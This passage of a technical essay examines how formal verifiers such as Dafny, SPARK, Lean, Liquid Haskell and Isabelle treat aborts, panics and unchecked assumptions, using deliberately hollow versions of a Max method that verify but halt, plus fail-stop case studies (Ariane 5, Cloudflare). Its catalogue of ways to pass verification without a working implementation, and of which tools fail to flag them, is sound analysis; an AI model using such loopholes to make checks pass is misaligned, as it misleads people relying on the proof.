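| What Dafny reports | an error if it cannot prove B | a warning, unless the statement has the attribute `{:axiom}` | no documented warning |

The dafny-lang community's manual treats `assume` as a temporary aid. A programmer assumes something to continue with the rest of a proof, then later replaces `assume` with `assert`. Two restrictions make this last step hard to forget. Dafny won't compile a method that contains a plain `assume`, and after a warning its commands return a success code only if the user passes `--allow-warnings`. Adding the attribute `{:axiom}` removes both restrictions and makes the programmer responsible for the assumption.

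The Dafny manual recommends `assume false` for finding the slow part of a proof, since everything after that statement verifies instantly. It calls this safe during development because `assume false` will not compile. `expect false` has the same effect on the verifier, but it does compile.

### What expect is for

One purpose of `expect` is to check code that Dafny cannot verify. The manual's example is an external method, `Random`, that should return a natural number smaller than its argument. Dafny cannot see the implementation, so the programmer puts a wrapper around it:

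```dafny
method {:extern} Random(limit: nat) returns (k: nat)

method CheckedRandom(limit: nat) returns (k: nat)
  ensures k < limit
{
  k := Random(limit);
  expect k < limit;
}
```

The wrapper meets its postcondition whatever `Random` does, because a result that is too large stops the program. Without the wrapper, the programmer would have to write `ensures k < limit` on `Random` itself, and a wrong result would reach the caller unnoticed.

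The manual describes two remaining gaps. One is that the verifier assumes k is not negative, because its type is `nat`, but nothing tests this. If `Random(10)` returned −3, the check −3 < 10 would succeed, and a caller could use −3 as an array index that the verifier had proved valid. Declaring the result of `Random` as an `int` and adding `0 <= k` to the check fixes this.

The other gap is the argument 0. No natural number is smaller than 0, so the postcondition of `CheckedRandom(0)` contradicts the type of k, and the call can never correctly return. A caller can therefore prove anything after the call, as with `MaxAny` on an empty array. Adding `requires n != 0` to both methods closes this gap.

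Programmers also use `expect` in tests. The command `dafny test` runs every method marked `{:test}`, and a failed `expect` in such a method fails the test. An experimental command, `dafny generate-tests`, writes tests by using the verifier to find inputs that reach each part of the code and converting the tested method's postconditions into `expect` statements. For a `Max` method on two integers, one generated test calls the method on 7719 and 7720 and checks that it returns the larger number.

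*A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes a test generator that also turns postconditions into runtime checks. The generated tests reached 79% of the statements in a library of Dafny utilities and 62% in the Dafny part of the AWS Encryption SDK.

The manual's other two uses of `expect` pair it with an `assert` of the same condition. If Dafny cannot prove the `assert`, a programmer can add an `expect` and run the program to see whether the condition is ever false. If Dafny has proved the `assert`, a failure of the `expect` at run time points to a bug in the compiler.

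In both cases the `assert` must come first. Under the formula for ignored aborts, with R set to true, the two orders require different things before a postcondition Q:

```
assert B; expect B    requires    B ∧ (B ⇒ Q),  which is  B ∧ Q
expect B; assert B    requires    B ⇒ (B ∧ Q),  which is  B ⇒ Q
```

In the first order, Dafny has to prove B. In the second, it has already assumed B when it reaches the `assert`, so the proof is trivial and won't reveal any mistake in B.

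### Three versions of Max that verify

Here are three bodies for the original contract of Max:

```dafny
// Version 1: always halts
{
  expect false;
}

// Version 2: a wrong answer, then a check
{
  m := 0;
  expect exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m;
  expect forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
}

// Version 3: a proved loop, then the same check
{
  // ... the loop of body (a), with all its invariants
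  expect exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m;
  expect forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
}
```

Version 1 is body (b). It never gives m a value, which Dafny would normally report as an error because a method must set its results before returning. But Dafny only has to prove at the end of the method that m was set, and it can prove this from the false assumption, along with everything else. At run time, the only guarantee is that no caller receives a wrong number.

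Version 2 gives the same guarantee, and it sometimes returns. It correctly returns 0 on the array [−4, 0, −1]. It halts on [3, 5] and on every other array whose largest element is not 0.

Version 3 returns on every non-empty array unless something outside the program stops it. Its checks make up to two extra passes through the array and could still reveal a compiler bug.

Dafny gives the same result for all three versions. To check whether an `expect` is redundant, a programmer can put an `assert` of the same condition directly before it. Version 3 should still verify, perhaps after a hint to the solver, while versions 1 and 2 must fail.

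### Conditions that a program can test

Ghost code in Dafny exists only for verification, and the compiler leaves it out of the executable. The condition and message of an `expect` cannot use ghost code, because the compiled program has to evaluate the condition.

If the contract of Max were `ensures IsMax(a, m)`, where `IsMax` is a ghost predicate equivalent to the two original clauses, this restriction would make Dafny reject `expect IsMax(a, m)`. But the programmer could copy the two `expect` statements from version 2, and the verifier would derive `IsMax(a, m)` from them.

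Other specifications need more work. The postcondition for sorting an array in place usually requires the array to have the same elements as before. In Dafny, the contract refers to the earlier contents with `old`, which compiled code cannot use. The body can instead copy the array at the start and compare the result with the copy.

Some conditions cannot be tested directly. Suppose a method's postcondition requires it to report whether an integer c is a perfect square, that is, whether x × x = c for some integer x. Dafny cannot compile a search through all the integers, but the body could still use `expect c == 0` and then return true. The condition in an `expect` only has to imply the postcondition, so a programmer can choose a much narrower one that is easy to test.

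For the same reason, ghost specifications don't protect against bodies (b) and (c). The conditions `false` and `a.Length <= 1000` don't refer to the postcondition, so they compile no matter what the contract contains.

### Assignment with expect

Dafny has a second form of `expect` for methods that report failure through their results. Such a method returns a value of a failure-compatible type, which is a type with a function `IsFailure()` that tells whether the call failed. The manual's example is `Outcome<T>`, whose values are either `Success(value)` or `Failure(error)`. The operator `:-` calls the method and tests its result:

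- `m :- TryMax(a)` stores the value in m if the call succeeded. If it failed, the calling method returns immediately and passes the failure on to its own caller.
- `m :- assert TryMax(a)` requires Dafny to prove that the call succeeds.
- `m :- assume TryMax(a)` assumes that it succeeds, without a test.
- `m :- expect TryMax(a)` also assumes that it succeeds, but the program halts if it doesn't.

The plain form leads to a normal return, so the caller's postcondition still applies. It also works only if the caller's first result can carry a failure. Max returns an integer, so it has to use one of the other forms, or handle the failure in its own code. Here is a pair of methods that should verify:

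```dafny
method TryMax(a: array<int>) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
  ensures r.Success? ==>
    exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == r.value
  ensures r.Success? ==>
    forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= r.value
{
  r := Failure("not written yet");
}

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  // ... contract as before
{
  m :- expect TryMax(a);
}
```

`TryMax` always fails, and its contract restricts only successful results, so it has nothing to prove. Dafny's documentation gives an equivalent for the assignment in Max, which in this case amounts to:

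```dafny
var tmp := TryMax(a);
expect !tmp.IsFailure(), tmp;
m := tmp.Extract();
```

The verifier assumes that `tmp` is a success, and the contract of `TryMax` then guarantees that the value inside it is the largest element, but the compiled program halts on every array. Neither method contains `expect false`, and `TryMax` looks reasonable to anyone who reads only its contract. Dafny would reject `Max` if it used `:- assert` instead, because the contract of `TryMax` does not guarantee success.

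Another Dafny statement, `m :| P(m)`, sets m to some value that makes P(m) true, and Dafny has to prove that such a value exists. A variant with `assume` skips this proof, but the manual doesn't describe a variant with `expect`.

### What Dafny reports about expect

The command `dafny audit` lists features of a program that might weaken the result of verification. The manual refers users to it because a program counts as verified only if it contains no unproven assumptions. An `expect` statement introduces such an assumption, at least until the program runs, but the manual does not list `expect` among the features the command reports.

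The table shows how this affects different ways of avoiding the work in Max.

| Body of Max | Warning during verification | Listed by `dafny audit` |
|---|---|---|
| `assume false` | yes | yes |
| `assume {:axiom} false` | no | yes |
| a call to an external `Exit` with `ensures false` | none documented | yes |
| an endless loop, with `decreases *` | none documented | yes |
| `expect false` | none documented | no |

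The audit lists methods that may run forever. The manual says that an endless loop cannot make a proof unsound, but that it is important for programmers to write one only on purpose. The same reasoning would justify listing methods that may halt. Instead, the audit recommends proving the condition of an `assume` or converting the statement to an `expect`. The conversion makes the program safer, because a false assumption can no longer lead to a wrong result, but it also removes the entry from the report. The related experimental option `--test-assumptions` inserts runtime checks for unverified assumptions that can be compiled.

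A script that relies on the audit's exit code would also miss the other entries, because the command returns 0 even when it finds something.

Dafny's optional flag `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` should catch the crudest uses of `expect`. Dafny's *Proof dependencies* (2023) introduced the flag, which has been available since version 4.4. To prove a goal, Dafny uses the solver to check whether the assumptions and the negation of the goal can all be true together. If they cannot, the solver can return a smaller set of statements that conflict. If the negated goal is not in that set, the assumptions contradict each other, and Dafny issues a warning.

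The post does not mention `expect`, so the following is inferred from how the flag works. In version 1, the assumption `false` is a contradiction by itself, so Dafny should issue a warning. In version 2, both conditions are true for any array whose largest element is 0, so there should be no warning. Body (c) should also produce no warning, because short arrays satisfy its condition. If version 2 began with `m := a[0] - 1`, a[0] would be greater than m, so the second condition could never be true and the warning should appear. The flag can therefore detect only an `expect` that fails on every allowed input.

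Even then, the analysis can miss cases, because the solver does not always return the smallest conflicting set. The analysis added about 30% to verification time in the Dafny team's experiments, and it can make fragile proofs fail.

The same analysis can log the statements that a proof did not need. In the post's example, a binary search has no postcondition, and the log lists its `return` statements as unused, so changing them would not make verification fail. For version 2, the log should list `m := 0`, because the proof relies only on the two `expect` statements. This would be a useful sign that the proof does not depend on the code's answer. The log would list no such statement for body (c), because its proof uses the whole loop.

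Dafny also has an experimental command, `dafny find-dead-code`, that looks for code no allowed input can reach. It might flag the code after an `expect` that always fails, but the manual warns that it can miss dead code and can flag code that is reachable.

### SPARK and .NET: tests that a build can omit

SPARK's closest equivalent to `expect` is `pragma Assume`. GNATprove does not check its condition but uses it to analyse the code that follows. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, GNATprove treats execution as stopping at the pragma if the condition is false. By default, however, the compiler ignores all assertions, including this one, so execution continues even if the condition is false. With the switch `-gnata`, the program tests the condition and raises `Assertion_Error` if it is false.

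Version 2 of Max would look like this in SPARK:

```ada
M := 0;
pragma Assume
  ((for some I in A'Range => A (I) = M) and
   (for all  I in A'Range => A (I) <= M));
```

GNATprove should accept it in either case. With `-gnata`, the program checks the assumption at run time and raises an exception on the array [3, 5]. Without the switch, it skips the check and returns 0.

Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* explains that the name `Assume` in an assertion policy determines whether the compiler checks or ignores the pragma's conditions. A release build can therefore keep these checks and drop those for other assertions. A third policy, `Disable`, removes an assertion from both the program and the proof. Under that policy, the SPARK version above would fail verification because GNATprove could no longer assume the answer.

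Sourceware describes the pragma as a way to record facts about the program's environment that nobody can prove from the code. In an example from AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, the programmer assumes that a clock counter is below the largest possible integer, since the device never runs long enough to reach it. GNATprove then proves that adding 1 cannot overflow. In another example, which resembles the `Random` wrapper, the programmer calls an external search routine and assumes that the result is either 0 or the position of the element, as the routine's documentation specifies.

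AdaCore warns that such assumptions can easily introduce errors and need careful inspection, but GNATprove's summary of results lists a check that succeeds because of a `pragma Assume` as proved. The summary has a separate column for checks that the user has justified instead of proving, but according to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, it counts only those justified with a different pragma, `Annotate`. The summary could therefore show no unproved or justified checks for a project even if one of its procedures began with `pragma Assume (False)`.

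The option `--proof-warnings=on` can reveal a `pragma Assume` whose condition is always false. The option is off by default because each check takes about a second. Like Dafny's flag, it should detect body (b) but not body (c). Human review covers both bodies. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* requires peer review of every justification, whether it uses `Annotate` or `Assume`.

The `Contract.Assume` method in Microsoft's Code Contracts, a library for .NET languages, has a similar double role. Microsoft's *Contract.Assume Method* describes it as an instruction to analysis tools to treat a condition as true even if they cannot prove it. At run time it is equivalent to `Assert`. But the compiler includes the call only if the build defines the symbol `DEBUG` or `CONTRACTS_FULL`, so a release build may not check the condition.

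The table compares the three statements for a Max that sets its result to 0 and then assumes the postcondition.

| Statement | When the program tests the condition | On [3, 5] with the test | On [3, 5] without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny `expect` | always | halts | does not arise |
| SPARK `pragma Assume` | if the build enables it, for example with `-gnata` | raises `Assertion_Error` | returns 0 |
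| .NET `Contract.Assume` | if the build defines `DEBUG` or `CONTRACTS_FULL` | fails an assertion | returns 0 |

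## Panics that return a default value in Lean and other proof assistants

A panic in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a tool for writing computer-checked proofs), usually prints an error message, returns a default value such as 0, and lets the program continue, whereas a failed `expect` in Dafny always stops the program. Because such a panic returns normally, the postcondition applies to the default value as it would to any other result.

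### Why Lean cannot have Rust's kind of panic

Lean uses one language for programs and proofs. A proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The proposition `False` is a type that has no values, so it has no proof.

Rust's `panic!()` can take the place of a value of any type because it never returns. If Lean had such a panic, it could take the place of a value of type `False`, which would be a proof of false, and anything follows from false. A function that loops forever would cause the same problem. Inoue (2025), in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, uses this comparison to explain why Lean functions must be total, meaning that they have a value for every input.

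Kenny Lau replied to Inoue that Lean's own `panic` is safe because it works only for inhabited types, those with a declared default value. `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, has the default 0, while `False` has no default. Dividing a natural number by zero also gives 0, without a message.

Others in the discussion disagreed about the justification. Riccardo Brasca argued that nothing in mathematics is undefined either, and James Hanson objected that mathematicians call things undefined all the time. Niels Voss gave a more practical reason, that proof assistants cannot yet handle partial functions conveniently. His explanation seems closer to the truth, since Lean can represent partial functions, but they make theorems harder to state and use.

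### An out-of-range read that equals 0

This Lean theorem is about reading position 7 of a two-element array:

```lean
example : (#[3, 5] : Array Nat)[7]! = 0 := rfl
```

Array access with an exclamation mark panics if the index is out of range. For proofs, Lean's library defines this access as a conditional that gives the element if the index is less than the array's length and the default value otherwise. Since the index 7 is not less than the length 2, the result is the default for `Nat`, which is 0. `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value.

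Early versions of Lean 4 hid the value of an explicit panic, so nobody could prove what it was. *lean 4 and panics* (Suomela, 2024) started a discussion in which Jason Rute argued for unpredictable values, which would prevent proofs about the panicking path. Kyle Miller replied that well-chosen defaults allow theorems without side conditions, and that such theorems are much easier to apply.

### What the running program does

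Suomela wrote a function that read past the end of an array, parsed the word "bad" as a number, panicked explicitly and asserted something false. The program reported that all was well with result 0 and ended successfully. Without the false assertion, the result was 123, the function's argument plus 0 for the out-of-bounds read and 0 for the failed parse.

Setting the environment variable `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC=1` makes a panic kill the process. Jannis Limperg explained that it is off by default because a program proved to multiply two numbers should multiply them when run, not crash.

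Even with this setting, a panic may have no effect. Here is an attempt at body (c) of Max, which should abort on arrays of more than 1,000 elements:

```lean
def maxC (a : Array Int) : Int := Id.run do
  if a.size > 1000 then
    panic! "too long"
  -- ... then a correct loop
```

Nothing uses the result of the panic, so the compiler may delete the panic, as it did in a similar function by Suomela. The panic also has no effect in proofs, where `maxC` equals the correct loop on every array. Writing `return panic! "too long"` instead makes the function return 0 for long arrays. The compiler then has to keep the panic, and the postcondition is false for any long array whose largest element is not 0.

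Panic messages can also disappear. In *panic! not working*, Weitz (2025) defined a constant string as a panic and saw an empty string with no error message. Lean computes constants at startup, before it begins reporting panics. A compiler optimization also moves constant expressions to startup, and in 2024 a known bug made it move even panics in code the program never called. With `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC=1`, such a panic could crash a correct program at startup.

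Voss raised the case of a programmer used to Rust, who might put a panic before a dangerous operation, such as deleting a folder, and expect it to stop the program. Mario Carneiro recommended exceptions for code that has to stop. He also explained that a compiled program should not return a valid result that differs from the one in the proof, but there is no guarantee that it won't panic.

### Which bodies of Max pass

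In Lean, the contract of Max can be a definition and a theorem:

```lean
def IsMax (a : Array Int) (m : Int) : Prop :=
  m ∈ a ∧ ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ m

theorem max_correct (a : Array Int) (h : a.size > 0) :
    IsMax a (max a)
```

If the body of `max` is `panic! "not written"`, then `max a` equals 0, and the theorem becomes the statement that 0 is the largest element of every non-empty array. Body (b) fails because this statement, although true for [−4, 0, −1], is false for [3, 5]. A default value passes verification only if it satisfies the postcondition or the rest of the code turns it into a value that does.

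Limperg gave an example of a function that multiplies by repeated addition and panics when the second number is 0. The panic equals 0, the correct product, so a proof by induction shows that the function always agrees with multiplication. But every call recurses until the second number is 0, so every call panics. With `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC=1`, the function should abort on every input, even though its proof is complete.

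A Max for natural numbers can have the same fault:

```lean
def maxNat (a : Array Nat) : Nat :=
  a.foldl max a[a.size]!
```

`foldl` goes through the array and keeps the largest value so far. The starting value should be an element of the array, but `a[a.size]!` reads one position past the end. In a proof this read equals 0, and no natural number is smaller, so the function returns the largest element of every non-empty array. When run, it normally prints an error message and then returns the right answer. With the abort setting, it should crash on every array. The same code for integers would fail verification, because it returns 0 for [−3, −5].

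A programmer can also choose the default, because `panic` uses whichever one is in scope. A function body could compute the right answer with a correct loop, declare it the default for `Int`, and then panic. The panic would equal the right answer in every proof. This saves no work, but it means that a Lean theorem cannot rule out a crash on a system where panics abort.

Lean has stricter alternatives. Plain `a[i]`, without the exclamation mark, requires a proof that the index is in range. For a branch that can never run, the Lean Language Reference uses `False.elim`, which requires a proof that the branch is impossible instead of a default value. Body (b) could not use it, because the array being non-empty does not lead to a contradiction.

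### Returning failure as data

Lean functions usually represent failure in their result type. An `Option Int` is either `none` or `some m`, where `m` is an integer, and an `Except String Int` is either an error containing a string or an integer result. A function with such a result type can fail and still be total, because failure is one of the values it can return.

As in Rust, the postcondition then has to rule out a Max that always returns `none`, which it can do by requiring an m such that `max a = some m` and `IsMax a m`.

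Such types also make it possible to state when a result exists. One participant in Inoue's discussion asked how to express in Lean that the square root of x/(x − 1) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. With default values, the expression has a value for every x, so there is nothing to prove. Lau defined versions of division and square root that can be undefined and proved the claim.

### Postconditions for exceptions in Std.Do

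`Std.Do` is Lean's library for reasoning about imperative programs, and its `mvcgen` tactic turns a Hoare triple into separate conditions to prove. The library has two short forms of postcondition, which the Lean Language Reference's *Predicate Transformers* defines:

- `⇓ r => Q` means that the program finishes without an exception and that its result satisfies Q. Its full name is `PostCond.noThrow`.
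- `⇓? r => Q` means that if the program finishes without an exception, its result satisfies Q. Its full name is `PostCond.mayThrow`.

Here is body (b) written with an exception, followed by three possible specifications:

```lean
def maxE (a : Array Int) : Except String Int :=
  throw "not written"

-- 1. exceptions forbidden
⦃⌜a.size > 0⌝⦄ maxE a ⦃⇓ m => ⌜IsMax a m⌝⦄

-- 2. exceptions ignored
⦃⌜a.size > 0⌝⦄ maxE a ⦃⇓? m => ⌜IsMax a m⌝⦄

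-- 3. exceptions allowed only on long arrays
⦃⌜a.size > 0⌝⦄ maxE a
⦃post⟨fun m => ⌜IsMax a m⌝, fun _ => ⌜a.size > 1000⌝⟩⦄
```

The double braces enclose the precondition and postcondition, and the corner brackets mark ordinary propositions inside them. In the two-exit formula, the three specifications set R to false, to true and to a.size > 1000. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* likewise notes that, for a program that always throws, the first form is unprovable and the second is trivially provable. The third is also unprovable here, because `maxE` throws on short arrays too.

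The tutorial's example of the third form is a supply of fresh numbers with an upper limit. The function that hands out the next number throws an exception when its counter reaches the limit, and the exceptional postcondition requires the counter to equal the limit. A version that always threw would violate this postcondition whenever numbers were left. A second function calls the first in a loop, so its loop invariant also needs a part for exceptions.

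None of these forms detects a panic. The tutorial verifies ordinary functions by treating them as programs in `Id`, which has no exceptions for `⇓` to rule out. `maxNat` would therefore pass verification even though it panics on every array.

`Option` results need similar care. If a program runs in the `Option` monad, the library treats `none` as an exception that carries no data, so `⇓` forbids it. If the program runs in `Id` and returns an `Option`, `none` is an ordinary result, and the postcondition has to exclude it.

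Lean is replacing this notation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes experimental `requires` and `ensures` clauses, which a newer tactic, `vcgen`, proves. For a Max that returns an `Option`, the postcondition could be `ensures | none => False | some m => IsMax a m`. In the newer library, a triple that does not mention exceptions forbids them, whereas a missing `signals` clause in JML places no condition on them. The developers scheduled a major release of `vcgen` for version 4.35.0.

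*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on such triples. For each of its 12,504 specifications, a model must write an implementation and prove that it meets the specification. The benchmark includes 603 Lean tasks written as Hoare triples for `mvcgen`. Nine models together solved 7.6% of these, compared with 26.8% of the main Lean tasks. Bursuc and colleagues think the rate was lower probably because `mvcgen` was new, and they expected rapid improvement, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

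### Liquid Haskell and Isabelle

Liquid Haskell adds logical conditions to Haskell's types. It can give `error`, Haskell's function for raising a fatal exception, the type `{v:String | false} -> a`. No string satisfies the condition `false`, so the checker accepts a call to `error` only where it can prove that the call never runs. This type forbids aborts as the precondition of Verus's `unreached` does, and it rejects body (b).

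Ignoring aborts would be riskier in Haskell than in Dafny, where the code after a call runs only if the call returns. Haskell is lazy, so it computes a value only when something needs it. A program can therefore set m to the result of a call that would abort, and keep running as long as it never uses m. A verifier that assumed `false` after the call would accept any claim about the code that runs next. Endless computations cause the same problem, so Liquid Haskell also checks termination by default.

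The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has a constant called `undefined` that belongs to every type. Like a Lean panic, it is a value of the type, but unlike Lean's default, that value is unspecified. A Max that returns `undefined` therefore can't be proved correct even for [−4, 0, −1], because nobody can prove that `undefined` equals 0.

In Isabelle, a definition can behave differently in proofs than in the program exported from it to a language such as Standard ML or Haskell. The function `Code.abort` takes a message and a computation. In proofs it equals the result of the computation, but in the exported program it raises an exception with that message. A programmer can also mark a whole constant with `code abort`, which keeps its normal meaning in proofs but makes it raise an exception in the exported program.

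This should be enough to verify body (b) with a complete proof. The programmer defines Max as "the m that occurs in the list and is at least as large as every element", without giving an algorithm, and marks it `code abort`. The postcondition is provable for every non-empty list, but the exported program fails on all of them. This does not violate any guarantee, because Isabelle guarantees only partial correctness for exported code.

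| Version of body (b) | Its meaning in a proof | Provable for every non-empty input? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean `panic!` | the default, 0 | no | normally prints a message and returns 0 |
| Lean `throw`, with `⇓` | an exception | no | returns an error value |
| Lean `throw`, with `⇓?` | an exception | yes | returns an error value |
| Liquid Haskell `error` | code that must be unreachable | no | raises an exception |
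| Isabelle `undefined` | an unknown value | no | raises an exception |
| Isabelle definition marked `code abort` | the largest element | yes | raises an exception |

### Verifiers with a choice of modes

Loom, a framework for building verifiers inside Lean, lets the user choose whether an exception counts as an error or as an acceptable ending, and separately whether to require termination. Documentation from Verified zkEVM, a project that verifies software for Ethereum, shows a Hoare triple with four parts: a precondition, a program, a postcondition and a condition for errors. The error condition has a default, so users can leave it out.

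The tutorial for `mvcgen` shows how a developer can build such a choice into a verifier. It defines a result type for translated Rust programs with three cases: success, failure with an error, and running forever. Failure counts as an exception, so each postcondition can permit or forbid it. Running forever has the weakest precondition false, so a program that never ends fails verification even with `⇓?`. If the developer made that precondition true instead, the verifier would accept an infinite loop as an implementation of Max.

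If a verifier has several modes, a user can check the two halves of Sekerinski's split formula separately. The first run accepts exceptions, and the second forbids them and uses the postcondition `true`. Body (c) would pass the first run and fail the second, so anyone reporting success needs to say which mode they used.

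## When stopping is the right behaviour

Body (c) of Max returns nothing for long arrays, but many engineers would still prefer it to a version that returned a wrong number. Stopping instead of giving a wrong answer is a safety guarantee that some systems rely on, though its value depends on what happens after the program stops.

### The case for stopping

Schlichting and Schneider's *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983) bases the design of fault-tolerant systems on a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* adds two properties that let other processors take over: they can detect the halt and still read part of the halted processor's storage.

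In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Gray applied the idea to software at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. He argued that each module should check its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stop if it finds an error. He defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing within the specified time. By these definitions, body (b) of Max is perfectly reliable but never available.

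*The Error Model* (Duffy, 2016) describes a similar policy in Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system. Midori checked contracts at run time, except where the compiler could prove them, and ended the process if one was false. Duffy's reason is that after a bug, nobody knows which of the program's data are still sound. When his team moved Microsoft's Speech Server to Midori, they found that 80% of requests in Taiwanese Chinese were failing. The original code ignored an error code, so clients had been getting gibberish. Shore warns in *Fail Fast* that software that works around errors fails "in mysterious ways later on".

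Where verified code calls unverified code, the same reasoning favours a checked assumption, such as Dafny's `expect`, over an unchecked one. CompCert, a verified C compiler, relies on such checks. *SECOMP* (2024) notes that two of CompCert's passes are unverified, so the compiler validates their output, and this validation can fail.

A failed check does not always have to stop the program. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, describes a compiler whose code and Lean proofs were the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A verified checker examines every optimization, and if it rejects one, the compiler continues with the program it had before. Max could do the same:

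```dafny
{
  m := FastMax(a);       // external and unverified
  if !IsLargest(a, m) {  // tests both ensures clauses
    m := SlowMax(a);     // the verified loop of body (a)
  }
}
```

If `FastMax` returns a wrong answer, `Max` now takes longer but produces a result. `Max` can still fail to return if `FastMax` aborts or runs forever.

### What stopping can cost

Fail-fast design needs something to take over after a process stops. In Tandem's systems, a backup process retried the failed operation. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems and found that only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. The others had depended on temporary conditions, such as the timing of events.

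Body (c) would belong with the one fault that recurred, because a backup copy given the same long array would also halt. Gray's evidence therefore supports stopping after transient faults, but not after an abort that the input alone determines.

A stop can also leave work half done. Gray notes that a process that fails may leave its database in a mess, and that a backup may have no record of what the process was doing. His remedy is the transaction, a group of changes that the system can undo together. A blockchain does this when a Move program aborts. Transactions can't undo physical actions, such as turning a rocket's nozzles.

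### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Both tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, but the number was too large. This raised an exception that the code did not guard against, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

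The shutdown followed the specification, which required a unit to report any exception, store the details and stop its processor. The units therefore satisfied R in the two-exit formula. The Board attributes this rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup can handle those, but not a design error in the software, which affects both copies.

The rocket could not recover from the shutdown, because a restarted unit could not easily recalculate its attitude in flight. The active unit also sent diagnostic data when it shut down. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. A fail-stop processor, as Schlichting and Schneider define it, would have halted without sending misleading data.

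The calculation that failed on Ariane 5 had no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an exception. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. This was wrong for one of the three, because Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's.

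The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". This contradicts the fail-fast rule, but it makes sense for a device that the rocket cannot fly without. Inspirel's *Cheating With Asserts* likewise says only that not running is better than running wrongly "in most cases".

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query generated a configuration file for the company's bot-detection model, which normally used about 60 features. The new file contained more than the 200 features for which the software had reserved memory.

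Cloudflare's newer proxy, written in Rust, called `unwrap` on the resulting error and panicked. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The failures began at 11:20 UTC, and most core traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

The proxy behaved like body (c) with a limit of 200. Cloudflare distributed the file across its whole network, so the same input caused failures everywhere.

Cloudflare's older proxy also received the file, but instead of panicking it gave every request a bot score of zero, much as a Lean panic returns a default value. Customers who blocked bots by their score would have turned away many legitimate visitors, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing. According to Prince, the older proxy's failure had a smaller impact, so the wrong scores did less damage overall than the panic, though not for every customer.

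Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places where the company could have contained the failure. The code reading the file could have used validated defaults instead of panicking, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot-detection module failed. The 2026 follow-up report describes the policy Cloudflare adopted. Where possible, a service keeps using its last good configuration. If it can't, it either runs with reduced functions or refuses traffic, whichever the team chose in advance.

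Cloudflare also banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. This ban alone would not have prevented the company's next global outage, on 5 December 2025, when code in another language, Lua, tried to use an object that did not exist. A broader new rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state.

Brooker (2025), in *What Now?*, wrote about the debate that followed the November outage. An engineer at Amazon Web Services, he argues that nobody can judge a crash by looking at one program, and asks three questions about the whole system:

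- Are failures likely to happen on many machines at once? If so, the system should reject whatever causes them and continue.
- Can a higher layer handle the failure, for example by replacing the crashed machine? Many systems can do this only if crashes are rare.
- Can the program continue in a meaningful way? A service can often use an old configuration, but a database that skips an update such as x = x + 1 may corrupt its data.

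The Cloudflare panic does badly on all three. Ariane's units also failed together, with no higher layer able to replace them, and the Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates. *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling*, a forum post about Cloudflare, suggests keeping a second version of a component for such cases, but only if it is an independent implementation, which Ariane's backup was not.

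### Returning an error value instead

A program can return an error value instead of aborting. According to Regehr, a computer scientist, an assertion should fail only if the program has a bug. Opening a file can fail even in a correct program, so the program should handle that failure as an error.

At Cloudflare, however, the Rust code already had an error value and panicked when it called `unwrap` on it. An error value gives the caller a chance to recover, but the caller still needs a way to handle the error.

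Error values leave a similar loophole. A routine that always returns an error, like the earlier `TryMax`, meets any contract that requires Q only of a successful result, `Ok(m)`. Proving that the routine always returns does not rule out such a routine.

Researchers in compiler verification openly accept that a verified compiler may fail to produce code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) calls a compiler verified if any code it produces preserves the meaning of the source program. By this definition, a compiler that rejects every program is verified, "although useless". The paper treats success as a quality issue, to be tested instead of proved. This is reasonable for a compiler people use, since they would soon notice if it rejected everything.

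If a contract does not guarantee success, later proofs may have to assume it. *SECOMP* builds on an earlier proof that assumed the compiler always succeeds. CompCert can fail, so *SECOMP*'s theorem needs the extra assumption that both parts of the program compile successfully.

A stronger contract states when success is required. If C is that condition, the contract has two parts:

```
result = Ok(m)  ⇒  Q(m)
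C               ⇒  result is Ok
```

Rinard proves both kinds of property for Axon's unoptimized path. The first is that any behaviour of the compiled program is a possible behaviour of the source program. The second is that the code generator produces a program whenever the source is well formed. He verified this path directly because a checker run on each output could always reject it, which would have made the second property effectively unprovable.

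For Max, the earlier method `TryMax` needs one more clause:

```dafny
method TryMax(a: array<int>) returns (r: Outcome<int>)
  // ... the two conditions on successful results, as before
  ensures a.Length > 0 ==> r.Success?
```

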